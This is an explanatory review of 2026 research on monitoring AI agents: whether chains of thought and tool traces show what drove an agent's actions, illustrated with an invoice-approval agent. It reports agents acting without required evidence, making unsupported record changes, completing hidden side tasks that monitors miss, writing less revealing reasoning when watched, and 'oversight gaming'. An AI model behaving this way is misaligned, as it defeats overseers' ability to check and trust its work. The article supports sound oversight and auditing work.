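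Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater" and concludes that the agent's knowledge from training determined the answer. The difference between subjects fits this explanation, because an agent can recall a scientific fact but usually has to calculate a sum. But the agent rewrote its later steps, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed and corrected the contradiction there. In those runs the written correction may have restored the answer, so an unchanged answer does not show that the text had no effect. The paper also describes 500 questions in one place and 30 audited traces in another, so it is unclear how many runs the percentages are based on.

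Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, avoided this problem by replacing the whole chain of thought just before the action. Their agents had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The researchers made two copies of a run that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write its reasoning for each, then swapped the two texts.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. It moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, although the correct status was in its context. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B also moved the locked file after the reasoning was swapped, in 41 of 104 pairs. But the swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B when it had to work out the file's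 status from a later event, so related models can depend on their reasoning to different degrees.

Other replacements suggest that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra text. On another set of saved prompts, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule when the model did not reason, compared with 6% when it did. When meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning, the figure was 47%. An accurate table of every file's status lowered it only to 32%.

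When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether the file was locked and left the rest of the reasoning alone, the agent's decision changed in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the agent's conclusion about what to do, even when that conclusion no longer fitted the stated fact. Auditors should therefore be careful about which statement they rely on. If the accounts agent writes that the price matches and that it will therefore approve the invoice, the statement that it will approve may predict the payment much better than the statement about the price explains it.

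In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) found a similar split in poker-playing agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. But the stated decision did not always follow from the reasoning before it. In about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, the agent estimated the situation correctly and stated a rule, then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule.

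### When a tool does the calculation

An agent may also fail to follow its written reasoning because it cannot work out what the reasoning implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* with tasks whose written steps fully determine the result. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the items' weights then give the score. In the other tasks, the written steps were answers to fact-checking questions, queries about a table, or step-by-step records of a program's variables.

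The researchers edited the written steps and asked 12 open models for the result again. They calculated

gap = F_ID − F_Strong,

where F_ID is the share of cases in which the original result followed from the model's own steps, and F_Strong the share in which this was true both before and after the edit. The average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own record of a program's variables in 74% of cases, but in only 16% both before and after the edit. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which matters to anyone who hopes to steer an agent by fixing its notes.

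In a second experiment, eight of the models passed the steps to a tool that calculated the result. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases, although the smallest models still struggled with the chemistry rubric. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. In the first experiment, a model that added up the edited rubric incorrectly looked the same as one that ignored it.

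The tool also makes the task easier to pass, because the model only has to copy the steps and can no longer substitute its own result. This probably explains the improvement on the programming task. Without the tool, larger Qwen models had followed the edits less often than some smaller models. Somov and colleagues think the larger models worked out the answer from the program itself instead of using the edited record.

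A company could use the same arrangement for invoices. The agent would record whether the price, quantity and delivery match, and ordinary software would approve the payment only if all three do. The checklist would then determine the payment, but it would not show why the agent ticked each box. An agent that trusted the office manager's email could tick "price matches" without comparing the prices.

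### Tasks too hard to do without writing

An agent's written reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models must write down some of their reasoning to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a piece of text. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each of which depends on the last, must therefore pass through the written text.

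Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. Hint tests mostly measure propensity, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. METR, which evaluates AI models, agrees in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning, rather than to a narrative of how it thought.

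In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two cases to show that the usefulness and faithfulness of stated reasoning need separate evidence. In one, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the networks could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In the other, the researchers found information inside the models that influenced their reasoning about security flaws, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common category, even when it had the correct answer.

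According to Korbak and colleagues, their argument implies only that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text. Other relevant reasoning may be missing, and people may not be able to understand what does appear. The argument might also fail for future designs that can reason at length without writing.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found influences missing from the text on tasks that did require written reasoning. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not have reached the answer first and justified it afterwards. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 chains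 of thought with the detail and up to 2,000 without it. The share of correct answers that depended on the detail is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the rate without it. If the model were right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R would be 0.2. In the experiment, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never presented either detail as a reason for the diagnosis.

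The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affected the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning, even though the model didn't name them as the source. The researchers tested another explanation, that the model needs to write out the rest of the diagnosis but can take the patient's sex into account at the last moment. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, stopped it where the answer had settled, and added the detail just before the model answered. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

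Bürger and colleagues' results weaken the claim that a hard task guarantees an informative chain of thought. However, they studied only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and their measure would give a perfect score to a model that listed every detail as influential. They suggest a narrower claim, which they have not yet tested, that an influence should become visible when the model needs many consecutive steps to process it. If they are right, an accounts agent that has to reconcile dozens of deliveries with several orders will probably write down the quantities it uses, and an auditor can check them. But a request to pay this week doesn't take many steps to process, so it could influence the same decision without appearing in the chain of thought.

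## What a monitor can conclude from a trace

A monitor, which may be a person or another AI model, usually has the trace of one run and has to judge whether the agent acted properly. It can ask four questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | In the invoice case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent access this information? | Did the contract's price clause reach the model? | A complete log of what the harness sent to the model |
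| Did it hold the required evidence before acting? | Had it received the agreed price, the quantity ordered and proof of delivery before it approved? | The same log, plus a list of the required evidence |
| Did this input drive the action? | Would it have held the invoice if the contract price had been $200? | A replay of this decision with the price changed |
| Would it act the same way in a changed situation? | Would it hold an overpriced invoice from another supplier? | New runs in that situation |

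A monitor with a complete trace can establish what information the agent had access to and check for the required evidence. It can find the $230 price clause, then the order for 40 chairs, then the email about their delivery in the text that the harness sent to the model before the approval. The company still has to decide whether an office manager's email counts as proof of delivery.

Answering the third question requires a replay, because an agent that compares prices can leave the same trace as one that pays whatever the office manager asks.

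Even a clear replay result covers only one decision. An agent that checks a 40-chair invoice against a one-page contract may not check a $90,000 invoice against a contract with volume discounts and two later amendments. To find out, the company has to run the agent on an invoice like that.

### Did the agent have the evidence before it acted?

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, turned the question of required evidence into a test that software can run. They studied consequential actions, which are tool calls that change something outside the agent, such as issuing a refund. For each such action *a*, they wrote a list R(a) of facts that the agent must establish first. They then defined support as

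Supported(a) ⇔ the agent establishes every r in R(a) before a.

An agent establishes a fact when the task description or an earlier tool result gives valid evidence of it for the right item. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2, but the agent looks up a different charge, C1, and finds that it was $49.99. The agent has not established the amount of C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. A $49.99 refund could therefore be correct in every detail but still unsupported.

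When the right decision is not to act, the agent must first look up the information that shows why, so an agent that refused every request without investigating would fail.

The benchmark has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, healthcare, and legal and financial work. In 86 static cases, the model only decides whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, the agent works with tools. It should investigate and take no action in 175 of these, take exactly one action in 131, and take several connected actions in 264. For example, a message to a customer may have to include the reference number that the refund tool returned. A program checks the log of each run against a list of requirements, without reading the model's reasoning or using another model to grade the run.

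Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, and ran every case three times. These are the success rates for each model in the harness associated with its family:

| Model and harness | Static judgement | Investigate, don't act | One action | Several actions in sequence | Several actions, flexible order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
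| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% | 37.7% |

The best overall score was 67.2%, although static judgements reached 97.7%. To check whether the static cases were just easier, the researchers gave three of the ten configurations the same single-action cases in both forms. These configurations judged at least 95% of the proposed actions correctly but completed at most 52% of the cases when they had to gather the evidence and act. A model's good judgement about a described situation is therefore weak evidence that it will investigate before it acts.

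Most single-action failures happened before the action. When agents acted, they did so before they had all the evidence 37.0 to 66.9% of the time, depending on the configuration. When agents waited until the evidence was complete, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth 83%. In cases that called for no action, agents stopped before finishing the required investigation 21.7 to 62.9% of the time. A check that runs just before a payment goes out would therefore address a common failure. Tasks with several actions also failed because agents sometimes did only part of the work.

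Passing such a check doesn't show that the agent used the evidence. Tool results show what information was available and the trace shows what the agent did, but Lin and colleagues caution that neither establishes what the model "internally relied on". For example, an agent could read the right contract, ignore it and approve a correct invoice, and the program would still count the approval as supported.

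To test how much the evidence mattered, Lin and colleagues changed it in 43 of the single-action cases and reran three configurations. When they withheld one decisive record, the rate at which agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points. In the 22 cases where they could alter a record to rule out the action, the rate fell by 55 to 70 points. The evidence clearly influenced these agents, but they still acted in about half of the runs with the record withheld.

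Across the three configurations, the agent acted without the record in 66 runs. In 65 of them, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record. A monitor that checked only for the right call would have passed nearly all of these runs, so monitors also have to read what the call returned.

Perhaps surprisingly, the agents acted much less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, compared with 23, 20 and 23 when the record was simply missing. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the record than to missing evidence alone.

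### Answers and changes without visible evidence

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, applied a similar check to agents that operate a web browser by looking at the screen. For each of 220 tasks, people listed the information that an agent would have to see to justify its answer, such as a product's price and dimensions. The agents could choose their own route through the website. Another model then examined the screenshots from each run. The results for the three commercial agents on the 70 English tasks were:

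| Agent | Answer appears to complete the task | … and the required evidence was on screen | … and the evidence supports the main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

Gemini appeared to complete 61 of the 70 tasks, but only 39 of its answers passed all three tests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but that statement never appeared on screen. Its search had returned only loosely related pages, with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout". In another example, an agent recommended a data analytics programme on the online course site Coursera as suitable for beginners without leaving the front page to open the programme's page.

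Both answers sound reasonable and probably came from the models' parametric memory. A monitor can conclude from the screenshots that the agent did not verify its answer on the website, but not that the answer is false. Nam and colleagues deliberately mark unverified answers as failures even when they are correct, because prices and availability change. They acknowledge that this can be too strict when an agent combines what it saw with common sense.

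The method is fairly reliable. Three people reviewed 27 of Gemini's runs in which the model judge had labeled the answer apparently successful but lacking the required evidence, and in 25 of them all three agreed that evidence was missing. Across a broader sample of 126 runs, the judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Some errors came from turning images into text. In one run, a product photo supported the answer, but the written description of the screenshot left out the relevant details, so the judge could not confirm the claim. Screenshots also don't show which of the visible information the model registered.

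Unsupported changes can do more damage than unsupported answers. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces APIFault, a tool that makes a necessary lookup fail and then examines every change the agent makes afterwards. It counts a change as supported only if the evidence for it came from a successful tool call or from details the user was authorised to provide. In airline customer-service tasks, agents that tried to work around the failure could still finish the task while making unsupported changes to the airline's records. Someone who checked only the final result could miss those changes.

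The same could happen if the accounts agent tried to open the supply contract, received an error and approved the invoice anyway. If the price happened to be right, the accounts would look correct. In the APIFault tests, agents made fewer unsupported changes when they were instructed to stop, hand the case to a person or verify the information again, but they also finished less work on their own. A company therefore has to decide which actions justify the delay.

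An agent can have evidence that forbids an action and still take it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of tasks for *EpiSEM-Bench*. In each pair, the user makes the same request, but the facts permit the action in one version and prohibit it in the other. They removed relevant facts, such as a payment authorisation limit, from the tools' output. Offering the agents a separate audit tool that could supply the missing facts reduced prohibited actions in all ten models. But some agents did not request the facts, and agents that obtained them did not always act appropriately.

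Some models that completed most permitted tasks also often carried out prohibited ones when they had all the facts. A monitor should therefore check both whether the agent had the evidence and what that evidence implies. Pairing a permitted task with a prohibited version of it helps with this, because an agent that always approves or always refuses will fail one of the two.

### When part of the record is missing

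All of these checks assume that the log is complete. If it isn't, the monitor can't tell from a missing entry whether the event happened.

Some products, such as Gemini Deep Research, return a report with links without showing the steps the agent took. A reader can check whether the linked pages support the report's claims. But unless the company that runs the product releases more data, the reader can't tell whether the agent opened those pages, whether it found them before or after it reached its conclusion, or what evidence it had before a given action.

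A log kept on the agent's side can also leave out what the agent did. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tests cases in which a request takes effect but the response never reaches the agent. The accounts agent might send a payment, receive no confirmation and send it again. Its log would show one failed attempt and one successful payment, while the bank's records would show two payments. The benchmark therefore scores each run by the state of the system the agent acted on, not by the agent's final message. A company can similarly compare the agent's trace with the payment system's records.

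Someone may also have changed the log afterwards. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs, logs that reveal tampering, and logs whose integrity a separate mechanism can attest. They found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. An outside auditor who receives such a trace therefore has to trust whoever kept it.

### What a provenance graph adds

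A long trace is hard to follow in chronological order, because an agent may use a file it created forty steps earlier, while two consecutive calls may be unrelated. A provenance graph instead links each tool call to its inputs and outputs.

Logs rarely contain these links, so software has to reconstruct them. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, start with exact matches. If an earlier call produced an item e and a later call c names that item in its arguments, the software draws a link when

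K(e) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅,

where K(e) is the set of names that identify the item, such as its file name or web address, and refs(c) is the set of names that appear in the later call. The software also looks for weaker signs, such as a value or search term that appears in both places. It keeps these as candidates instead of treating them as established links. A language model can then propose corrections to the graph, which remain distinguishable from the exact matches.

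In one example, an agent uses a series of physics tools to calculate a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows that several constants feed into one intermediate result, which feeds into two further calculations. This was hard to see in the log, where related calls can be far apart. The graph is useful for checking whether the agent combined the right quantities.

The method works less well when the important step is a decision inside the model. Suppose the accounts agent approves the invoice with a call that contains only the invoice number and the total of $9,200. An exact match links the approval to the invoice, but not to the contract or the office manager's email, although either could have determined the decision. A weaker match on the $230 price might link the invoice to both the contract and the purchase order, but it wouldn't show which of them, if either, the agent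 compared with the invoice.

A provenance graph therefore shows paths by which information could have influenced an action. According to Wang and colleagues, an auditor always has to infer whether the action depended on a particular item, for example by replaying the run, removing an item or tracking how information flows through the system. The graph can still save work by showing which inputs to change in a replay. If the log is complete, it can also rule out some paths, since a file whose content never reached the model in any form cannot have affected that run. The model may still have known the same facts from training.

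The accuracy of reconstructed graphs is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand, but they describe the results so far as preliminary.

### Monitors that see only actions

So far the monitor has relied on tool calls and their results. Many monitors can also read the agent's reasoning, and several studies have measured how much this helps. Most of these studies test whether a monitor can spot bad behaviour, which is easier than identifying the input that caused it.

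In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents worked on a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, while also completing an unrelated side task without drawing attention to it. A second model read the transcript and estimated how likely it was that the agent was doing something other than its assigned task. METR set the threshold so that each monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs. The average share of successful side tasks that the monitors caught was:

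| Agent | Monitor without the reasoning | Monitor with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

The reasoning helped monitors much more with GPT-5 than with Claude. This may be because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, or because the monitors often caught Claude without it anyway. The two rows use different selections of runs, so they do not show which agent is easier to monitor. The study was also small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks.

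When GPT-5 was the monitor, it tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then write a short answer to a file. A log of actions contains little evidence of that reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the model's final answer did much worse than those that saw its reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning explicitly connected the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer left out that connection, even though the researchers had asked for a brief explanation.

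Reasoning adds less when a monitor is predicting whether a run will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained classifiers to predict success for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 37 tasks. Reasoning alone gave an AUROC of 0.886. Actions and tool results together gave about 0.91, and adding the reasoning barely changed that. This is plausible because tool results often show directly whether a task is going well, whereas they may not show an agent's intentions. The analysis covers only one model because the other two in the study did not expose their reasoning.

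In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, monitors often did better with selected passages than with the whole transcript, though monitors that saw only actions were never the best of those compared.

Some researchers deliberately withhold the agent's reasoning from the monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) does so because training can make reasoning illegible, stated reasons are not always faithful, and future models may reason without producing readable text. A monitor that uses only actions and tool results would be less affected by these problems.

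There are already signs that access to reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI warns that such models could evade monitors, but it bases this warning largely on tests that instructed the model to do so, and it found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors with the full context also did worse on Astra at most output lengths. OpenAI still monitors full runs, including the reasoning, but says auditors also need methods that do not depend on the reasoning.

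A company that can read the reasoning should therefore use it to choose which runs to examine, and then test what it finds. Mouseli and Moayedi reach a similar conclusion from their experiments with locked files, where changing the reasoning and watching the agent's behaviour was more informative than reading the text alone.

### Could monitoring make traces less informative?

If a company rewards agents during training for opening the right files and citing them, the agents might learn to open and cite files that have no effect on their decisions. People change where they look when they think someone is watching, and an agent might likewise open and cite such files if it learns from its instructions that someone will check its trace.

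Agents may read and cite files for show, but this is a conjecture that none of the studies discussed here tests directly. To support it, an experiment would have to show that agents open more files when someone rewards or monitors them for it, and that the contents of the extra files don't affect what the agents do.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the conjecture is reasonable. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some of their search agents had learned to earn a reward for discussing search results without searching any better. But that experiment concerned written reasoning, and the agents may not have opened anything for show.

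Agents can also change what they write when they know about a monitor. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, agents' reasoning was more revealing when they believed that nobody would read it, while monitors of their actions did about equally well either way. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. Opening a file only to satisfy a log check would fit this definition, but the definition is not evidence that agents do this.

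More lookups also don't necessarily make an agent more careful. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records to cases with missing evidence, agents made 1.0 to 1.2 more information calls per run on average, without a clear change in how often they acted. The agents had not been rewarded for the extra calls, so they weren't making them to impress a monitor, but the result shows that the number of reads can rise without any improvement in the decision. In *EVIDENT*, runs with well-supported answers were not consistently longer than the other apparently successful runs, and for some agents they were shorter.

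This is a good reason not to reward the number of files an agent opens. A rule that requires the price from the right supplier's contract is harder to satisfy with pointless reads, because the agent has to find the correct document. An agent could still open that contract and ignore it. Changing the contract price in a replay would expose this, as long as the agent doesn't treat the replay differently from real work. The same replay could also test the conjecture if it were run on two agents that differ only in whether their training rewarded reads.

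### A procedure in proportion to the risk

Replaying every decision would cost too much, and most decisions don't warrant it. A company can log every run in full, check the required evidence for every consequential action, and replay a sample of those actions.

The company should log the exact text that reached the model at each step, including instructions and saved notes that the harness inserted, summaries from compaction, and the arguments and results of every tool call. It should also record the model version and settings, save the agent's state before consequential actions, and keep the payment system's own records. Full logs are bulky and can contain private information, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. If a provider withholds part of the record, the log should mark the gap.

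Someone who understands the work can list what the agent must establish before each kind of consequential action. For an invoice, the list might include the price in the current contract with that supplier, the quantity on the matching order, and proof of delivery. Ordinary software can check most of this before the payment goes out. It should confirm that each lookup succeeded, that it concerned the right supplier and order, and that the values permit the payment. If evidence is missing, the agent can look again for small payments and pass large ones to a person.

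If the agent approves 4,000 invoices a month, the company could replay the largest ones, any that look unusual, and 60 of the rest chosen at random. The random ones matter because a sample of only suspicious cases can't show how common a problem is.

For each of the 60 invoices, the experimenter returns to the saved point before the approval and runs the decision 20 times with the original contract price and 20 times with a plausible lower one. The lower price replaces the original in every document and note that states it. This takes 2,400 runs and involves no real payments. Twenty runs of each version are too few to measure a small effect, but they can distinguish an agent that almost always holds an overpriced invoice from one that pays regardless of the contract price.

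If 5% of the approvals in this group ignored the price, the chance that a random sample of 60 would include none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if changing the price makes a clear difference in all 60 cases, the company can be fairly confident that the agent ignores it in less than 5% of such approvals. If the change makes no difference in one of the cases, the experimenter should first look for an unchanged copy of the price, such as one in the email thread. The company can test other inputs in the same way, for example by removing the office manager's request to pay this week.

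*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software for such tests. It sits between an agent and its tools, records each run and changes what a tool returns, so that a developer can compare runs with and without the change. In its tests, five agents passed about nine in ten cases when a tool failed outright, but only about half when the tool returned poor data. Replays should therefore include believable wrong values as well as missing files.

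**Testing changed situations.** Replaying past invoices cannot show how the agent will handle a new kind of invoice. To test that, the company needs a fixed set of paired cases in which the agent should approve one version and hold the other. The set might include a new supplier, an amended contract and an unusually large order. The company should rerun the set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the harness. Lin and colleagues compared two harnesses for the same Qwen model on 570 cases, counting a case as a success if the agent completed it in at least two of three runs. On 134 of the cases, the agent succeeded in only one harness.
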